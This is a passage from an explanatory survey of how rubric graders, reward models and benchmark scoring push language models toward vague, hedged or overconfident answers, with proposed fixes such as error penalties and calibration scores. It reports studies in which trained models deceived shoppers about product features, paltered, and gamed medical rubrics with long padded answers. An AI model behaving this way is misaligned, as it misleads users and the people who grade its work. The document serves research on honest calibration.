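| Mentions regional differences, lists symptoms | 0.6 | +0.10 | 0.3 | −0.125 |
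| Gives a usual interval | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| Gives a usual interval in other words | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| Asks where the patient lives | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.4 | −0.025 |

With correct grading, training would make the first answer less common and the two useful schedules more common. The false award makes the first answer more common and does not make the schedules more common. It also puts the reward for the answer that actually asks for the location further below the average. Dividing by the spread of the rewards changes the size of these differences but not their signs. Fan and Yoon found that correcting a single award can reverse an update in this way, but they do not report how often this happens.

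### Requiring evidence for each award

The remedy replaces the judge's yes-or-no decision with three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer correctly fulfils the requirement, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The credit is the lowest of the three scores. A careless judge might give the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction, but if it detects that the answer contains no question about the location, coverage is 0, which makes the credit 0. An answer that gives a wrong number has coverage but should fail on satisfaction.

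The same judge gives all three scores, so if it credits content that is missing, it could make that error in all three. The reward therefore includes a check by a separate reader, the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The reader sees only the answer being scored and has to use it to solve multiple-choice questions about the case. Training used only questions that the reader could not solve without seeing that answer.

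One of their test questions, about a message to a patient, is when the patient should return if there is no improvement. The options are after another 24–48 hours, another 2–3 days, another 5–7 days, or a 10-day course of treatment. The instruction to return "if things don't improve soon" fits all four, so the reader could only guess. The reader's score depends on how many possibilities the message rules out, provided that the questions cover what matters.

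Fan and Yoon also pair each prompt with a version that changes one fact, such as the patient's age, and give each version its own rubric. A generic answer that ignores the fact then fails the requirements that depend on it. During training, they give more weight to the kinds of requirement the model misses most often, and they reword unclear requirements. For example, a remark about regions can easily satisfy "considers the patient's location" but not "asks for the patient's location". They revised about 45% of the HealthBench requirements at least once.

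The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant of that training method. The PubMedQA questions are about medical research and have yes, no or maybe answers, so accuracy does not depend on a judge. HealthBench-Hard has difficult health conversations, and its scores here are for accuracy.

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
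| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench-Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO every time, but Dr. GRPO achieved most of the gain without these changes to the reward. Removing the coverage and support checks from the 4B model's training lowered its HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, while keeping the checks but freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers did not repeat the deletion test with the new reward, which would have shown more directly whether vacuous credit became rarer.

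### How many false awards involve vagueness

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had studied false awards a few months earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the newly credited requirements, by weight, three stronger judges all rejected.

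With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. A better judge therefore prevented most but not all of the false awards.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false awards and sorted the descriptions into groups. The shares in the last two rows follow from their totals for broader categories.

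| Why the award was false | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer contained only one of two required elements | 32.9% |
| The answer addressed only the general topic | 21.1% |
| The answer never made the required claim, and the judge inferred it | 17.9% |
| The answer lacked a required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |
| The answer gave a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| The answer listed too few items | 3.1% |

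The second and third rows, together 39% of the cases, are closest to the stent example. In most of the other cases, the answer made only some of the required claims. The division is rough because an answer that addresses only the general topic may still be very specific about something the rubric did not ask for.

### Detailed answers that are worse

A poor answer can also score well on a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one they had trained on medical questions using GPT-OSS-120B. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

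On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

These answers were not vaguer. The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of requirements to include something that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of requirements to avoid something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Some of the added material may still have been empty, since a stock disclaimer can satisfy a safety requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational,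 because they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after training on medical rubrics, a 4B model's score on HealthBench's detailed requirements rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate requirements by physicians, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers also became four times as long, and one didn't mention calling an ambulance until after more than 2,000 characters.

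The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to find out what the reward paid for:

| Edit | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

This judge gave no credit for mentioning a topic, so a vague answer would have gained nothing, but a list of specific terms would have earned a lot of credit even without the key advice. Whether a rubric encourages vague remarks or unnecessary detail therefore depends on which mistakes the judge makes and what the rubric leaves out.

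*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by grouping related requirements and giving credit only if an answer meets every requirement in a group. Each group also has a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 35.0 on the detailed requirements and 36.8 on the physicians' requirements. The untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' requirements, partly because it gave cautious answers that left most of the detailed requirements unmet.

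### Training on human approval

Many models also learn from human approval. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Raters have no list of requirements to check, so a vague phrase succeeds if they like it.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of such training in *Machine Bullshit*, using simulated shopping conversations. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The language model has a list of features, which may be incomplete. The researchers compared two small Llama models before and after training to satisfy users, and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four kinds of misleading language:

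- empty rhetoric: fluent, persuasive text without substance
- weasel words: vague phrases that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say"
- paltering: true statements that mislead by leaving something out
- unverified claims: confident statements without evidence

After training, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, weasel words by 26.8%, paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. More than 80% of the answers now got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In more varied tests with 100 kinds of assistant, each form of misleading language rose by between 7.9% and 9.9%.

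In one conversation, a user wanted an OLED television. Before training, the model replied that the list did not specify the panel type for two of the televisions and that the third was not OLED. After training, it no longer disclosed that this information was missing, and instead said that the first two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. "Could potentially" makes this claim almost impossible to refute, yet the claim still suggests that the televisions might be what the user wants.

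But the main change was towards false commitments. The table shows what Llama-3-8b told users about the feature they wanted.

| What the model's list showed | Training | Said the product had it | Said this was unknown | Said the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature not specified | Before | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| Feature not specified | After | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Feature missing | Before | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
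| Feature missing | After | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

The index that compares a model's claims with its beliefs rose by 0.285, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's statements to users depended less on its estimates of whether a product had the feature, though those estimates did not become much worse.

Vague language also did less harm than the other forms. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form lowered the value of users' purchases with the other three held constant. After training, weasel words and empty rhetoric did no measurable harm, unverified claims remained harmful, and paltering became almost twice as harmful.

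The labels are uncertain because people disagreed about what counts as misleading language. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though o3-mini matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases. Vague wording may also be appropriate. Five other models used weasel words in 36% to 83% of their answers to political questions, where a firm answer might have been less accurate.

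### Raters who dislike doubt

Other evidence suggests that training on human approval makes models hedge less. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the training data of an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

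People treat a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment in the same paper, participants relied on plain answers to difficult geography questions about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It measured how closely the votes matched various traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. More confident statements scored +0.10, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05 and an avoidant tone scored −0.07. These correlations are weak, and confident answers may have won partly because they were more often right.

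Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *One Bias After Another* by changing only the wording. They gave five reward models the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred a wrong answer without the opening to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. One of the five was the reward model from the 2024 paper, but another led a current ranking of reward models, so the bias is not limited to older models.

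Judging models can have the opposite bias. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026; a different team from that of *Machine Bullshit*) reworded 96 answers to questions about pictures. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added an introduction and a closing sentence, neither of which contained new facts. Three current judging models scored the reworded answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average, up from averages between 2.1 and 2.4. The test did not separate the effect of the hedges from that of the added sentences.

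In one training dataset labelled by GPT-4V, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. A 7B model used 2.3 times as many hedges per answer after DPO training on such labels, though longer answers may explain part of this increase.

The two biases may concern different kinds of hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" warns the reader that the answer may be wrong, while "there appears to be a bench" sounds careful without warning the reader much. A model that learns from both biases could stop admitting doubt but still use vague phrases. The shopping models showed this pattern, using more weasel words but rarely telling users that a feature was unknown.

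Developers can reduce both biases without new human ratings. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues identified the concepts active inside the model when it processed each answer, then labelled the answer preferred or rejected based on how many of those concepts were also active when the model processed the picture. With these labels, preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges.

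Fein and colleagues instead corrected the reward models. They compared each model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and treated the average difference as the part that represents hedging. They removed this part before the model calculated its score. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could identify the right answer, but preferred hedged answers where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

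## When a vague answer is the honest one, and how to price it

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by giving an exact answer even when it has almost no idea. The opposite pressure, toward vagueness, produces empty specifications and bland captions. A designer who removes one pressure can easily create the other.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Suppose someone asks a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people it has no information about. If it guesses, it will get about three right and the rest wrong, and will still outscore a model that leaves every answer blank.

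Some gaps in a model's knowledge are hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be roughly as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions or answer them less precisely, but right-or-wrong grading discourages both. A guess of "September 30" has a small chance of earning a point, while "sometime in autumn" would normally earn nothing, even if the model has no reason to believe anything more precise.

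Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details.

A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last row follows from the others.

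| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost even a twentieth of a point, the other model would rank higher. The comparison shows that scoring by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives more wrong answers. It doesn't show that this scoring caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many ways.

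In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and decline if their two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would have a reason not to use the method.

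### When to answer

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is above zero, and so better than declining, when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
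| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

KnowRL's rewards of 2, 1 and −1 follow the same scheme with λ = 2, because subtracting 1 from each gives 1, 0 and −2. The abstention run in *Honesty Is a Race* also used this rule, but with the equation solved for the penalty instead of the confidence.

No single penalty for errors suits every use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose giving each test question its own confidence threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and that it will lose 3 points for an error. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A tester can then raise the threshold and see whether the model declines to answer more often and makes fewer errors, without asking it to state its confidence.

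Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when the scoring rule was included in the question. Without the rule, GPT-5-mini had presumably been declining some questions that it could have got right by guessing.

Other models barely respond to a stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and tested them on mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while one that declines everything gets 0. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't undo training in which any answer scored at least as well as declining.

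### Training a model to decline

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each of six penalties, from 0 to 20. The training set was 80,000 logic puzzles, about a third of them hard, in which the model had to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth.

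The model trained without a penalty almost never declined, and 84% of its answers were right. The models trained with a penalty of 1, 2 or 5 declined about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and at least 95% of the answers they gave were right. They had learned to decline where they were likely to fail, which is what we want from honest abstention.

Higher penalties made training less stable. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles by step 80 but 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up declining everything.

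The collapse was a failure of training, like the one in the maze. A penalty of 20 does call for caution, since answering requires 95% confidence, but the model trained at λ = 10 would still have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under that penalty, while declining everything earns 0.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

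| Trained with λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The small penalty removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one point. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 is a much worse trade-off, because the model loses about seven right answers for each further error it avoids. That is justified only if an error really does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

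The λ = 1 model also often said "I don't know" to puzzles it could solve on another attempt. When the researchers asked it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it gave an answer, the share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and the share it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model on a mix of penalties, stating the current penalty in the prompt. The share of questions it declined to answer varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Stating the threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, may therefore work well only with better training than this.

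### Saying less instead of nothing

Someone who doesn't know a painter's birth year may still know the decade, and answering "I don't know" would withhold that. Jiang and colleagues designed Conformal Linguistic Calibration for such cases. It replaces an uncertain claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be true. Earlier work dropped doubtful claims from long answers, but that doesn't help with a short answer that makes only one claim.

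The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model 100 times, group the answers by meaning and count each group.
2. Start with the most common answer and add others, taking those closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 comes before 2016, even if the model said 2016 more often.
3. At each stage, have a language model write a claim that fits all the answers included so far and none of the rest.
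4. Use questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 answers a claim has to cover for such claims to be right often enough.

In one example, a model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its most common answer, Kiev, was wrong. The first rewrite, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong, but the next, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", was right.

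The claim becomes vaguer as the model's own answers vary more, so the vagueness reflects real doubt. But if the model gives the same wrong answer all 100 times, the first three steps detect no doubt. The fourth step can only make up for such cases on average, by requiring wider claims elsewhere.

### What the guarantee covers

The developer chooses a maximum error rate and how confident to be that the true rate is below it. For each candidate threshold in step 4, the method calculates how unlikely the observed results would be if the true error rate were above the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 50% and the claims are wrong on 450 of 1,000 test questions. If the true rate were 50% or more, fewer than one in 1,000 such tests would produce so few errors, so the threshold passes.

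This guarantee applies to the average over questions like those in the test set. An individual claim may be more or less than 50% likely to be right. For example, the claims could be mostly right about places and mostly wrong about dates. The guarantee may not hold for other kinds of questions.

The guarantee also depends on what the grader accepts. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues instruct the grader not to mark an answer down for being too general. If the correct answer is "Lion", then "Living thing" and "Something" both pass. "Somebody wrote it" passes as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A system that answered "something" to every question would therefore meet any error limit.

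The actual system did not go that far. Jiang and colleagues tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. On both, the share of right answers rose steadily as the claims became wider and stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, whereas nearly all empty claims would have passed. On SimpleQA, the small model's wider claims were right more often than GPT-4o's exact answers, which were right 38.2% of the time.

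The researchers also compared rewriting with abstention, using the same 100 answers to decide which questions to decline. Rewriting did much better on SimpleQA, where the model was rarely confident enough to answer anything. On Natural Questions, rewriting improved accuracy more steadily, while abstention became erratic when few questions were left.

The comparison favours rewriting because a wide claim counts as fully right. It also matches the share of questions declined with the share of sampled answers that a claim covers, but the two may not represent equal losses of information.

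To measure how much information the wider claims lost, the researchers calculated how surprising each claim would be to someone who knew only the question. "A coastal city" is a less surprising answer than "Los Angeles", so it counts as less informative. On both datasets, informativeness fell steadily as accuracy rose. When the researchers just asked the model to make its answer less specific until it was confident enough, it often gave up far more information than it needed to.

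They then trained a model on 3,770 of these rewrites to widen claims directly. The model raised the factual precision of biographies, but some of its rewrites were much more useful than others. It replaced the claim that the village of Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district with the claim that it is in a district of Maharashtra, India, which is still informative. It replaced the claim that Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals, a type of cricket match, with the claim that the number was "a positive integer". Anyone who knows that Rackemann played in such matches learns nothing from this. If the original claims were wrong, a grader that ignores how wide a claim is would treat both rewrites as equally good corrections.

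### Charging for width

One answer is to charge the speaker for the width of a claim as well as for errors. If the answer is a number, statisticians can use the interval score, which is lower for better answers. For a range from l to u, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the range misses the true value)

The designer chooses α, the share of ranges that ought to miss. With α = 0.1, every year by which a range misses costs 20 points. The painter was born in 1871, so the scores are:

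| Answer | Width | Charge for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1874 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1801–1900 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 1875–1876 | 1 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 81 |

The safe answer "the nineteenth century" now does worse than a narrow range that is slightly wrong.

A speaker gets the best expected score by reporting their real uncertainty. Raising the upper end by one year always loses them 1 point, but avoids losing 2/α points if the true year is later than the range. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of a later year is above α/2, and the same holds for lowering the lower end. With α = 0.1, the speaker should leave a 5% chance on each side of the range, which means giving the range they are 90% sure of.

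We can apply this to the two speakers from the beginning. Suppose the one who has read the register is 95% sure of 1871 and thinks there is a 5% chance that the entry said 1874. The one with the school photograph thinks every year from 1861 to 1880 is equally likely. The table shows the average score each can expect.

| Answer | Speaker who read the register | Speaker with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
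| 1871 | 3 | 100 |
| 1870–1879 | 9 | 55 |
| 1861–1880 | 19 | 19 |
| 1801–1900 | 99 | 99 |

The first speaker does best by naming the year and the second by giving the 20-year range. If both say "the 1870s" and the year was 1871, they still get the same score, but the first speaker, who knew the year, could have scored higher by naming it. Evasion no longer helps, and the designer does not need to know what either speaker had seen.

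To use the score in RL, a developer would reverse its sign, so that lower scores bring higher rewards. They would still have to decide how heavily to penalize errors relative to vagueness. With α = 1, a miss adds only 2 points per year, and the speaker with the photograph would again do better by guessing, with an expected score of 10 for saying "1871" compared with 19 for the honest range.

### Why "80%" can be scored and "might" cannot

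A speaker can also keep the exact year and state how likely it is to be right. The Brier score grades such statements. If the speaker states probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Again, lower is better. A claim made with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

If the speaker really believes that the probability is q, the expected score is

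q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The speaker controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected penalty. Someone who is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say 60%, 0.28 if they say 80% and 0.40 if they claim to be certain.

"It might have been 1871" gives the grader no value of p, so the score depends on how the grader reads "might". A grader who reads it as 30% would give 0.49 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. One who reads it as 60% would give 0.16 if it is true and 0.36 if it is false. A speaker who could choose the reading afterwards would choose 60% for a true claim and 30% for a false one, and would get 0.16 or 0.09.

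*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) includes an example report that gives a 75% likelihood that a patient's symptoms indicate deconditioning (loss of fitness) and a 25% likelihood that they indicate asthma. Once doctors know the diagnosis, they can score both numbers, but they could not score a statement that either condition "might" be the cause.

The Brier score, where lower is better, does not penalize vague claims. A speaker who is 99% sure that a painter was born in the nineteenth century expects a score of about 0.01 for that claim, compared with 0.24 for an honest 60% on 1871. Someone other than the speaker therefore has to choose the claim, for example by asking how likely it is that the painter was born in 1871.

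Stated probabilities may not be the best way to decide when to decline to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their mathematics models, trained with Reinforced Hesitation, with one trained to state its confidence and answer only when that confidence was above a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did. Numbers can also sound absurd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

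### Matching hedges to confidence

Words such as "might" are easier to grade if someone first measures how readers understand them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does this with language models as the readers. The researchers collected hedges, put each one into a range of statements and had several models rate how confident the hedged statements sounded. For each hedge they recorded the average rating and how closely the ratings agreed.

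The system then rewrites an answer in three stages. First it estimates how confident the original sounds, as a number μ between 0 and 1. Then it corrects this number using a curve fitted to earlier answers that were known to be right or wrong:

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), σ turns the result back into a probability, and w and b are the fitted values. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, an answer that sounded 90% sure would come out at about 65%. Finally, the system looks up hedges that readers take to mean roughly that level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them, for example changing "certainly 1871" to "probably 1871".

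In tests on three question sets with five model families, the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy shrank by 58% in the best case. People might interpret the hedges differently from the models that judged them.

The researchers also propose a measure, Faithfulness Divergence, of how far an answer's wording misleads its readers. It takes the spread of confidence levels that different readers infer from the wording and calculates how much that spread would have to change once they learned whether the answer was right. It multiplies this change by how strongly the readers agree, so a wrong answer scores worse if everyone took it to be confident.

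This makes sense as a description of harm, but it could be risky to use as a training reward. A wrong answer that sounds 80% sure on average scores about 1.9 by the paper's formula if readers largely agree (a strength of 25.8, as in one of the paper's examples), but 0.9 if their readings vary widely (a strength of 1). A model trained to lower this score could learn to use hedges that people interpret differently. The rewriting system avoids this because it tries to preserve the original level of agreement.

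### Free text

All these scores need a known answer, and a score for width also needs a way to measure it. Years have an obvious scale. Places are harder to measure. "Kyiv", "Ukraine" and "Europe" are clearly in order of width, but it is not obvious how much larger the penalty should be for "Europe" than for "Ukraine". For a sentence such as "her later work is more personal", there may be neither a scale nor an agreed answer.

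The measure of surprise that Jiang and colleagues used works on any sentence, but it doesn't measure truth, and it depends on the predictions of the model used to calculate it. In other cases, an answer can't be judged by its words alone. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

Kalai and colleagues can fit a long answer, such as a biography, into their framework by treating it as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say counting degrees of error would be natural. Under that rule, a biography of 40 claims, each independently 98% likely to be true, has only a 45% chance of counting as right. With λ = 1, the model should decline to write it, even though about 39 of its claims would be true on average.

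Grading each claim separately avoids this, but then the model can fill its answer with safe claims. To penalize that, a grader needs a list of what the answer should have settled. The wrong outputs in SpecRL and the multiple-choice questions in MetaRubric are lists of this kind. They let a grader measure how much a text rules out without a numerical scale, but only on the points that a person or model included in the list.
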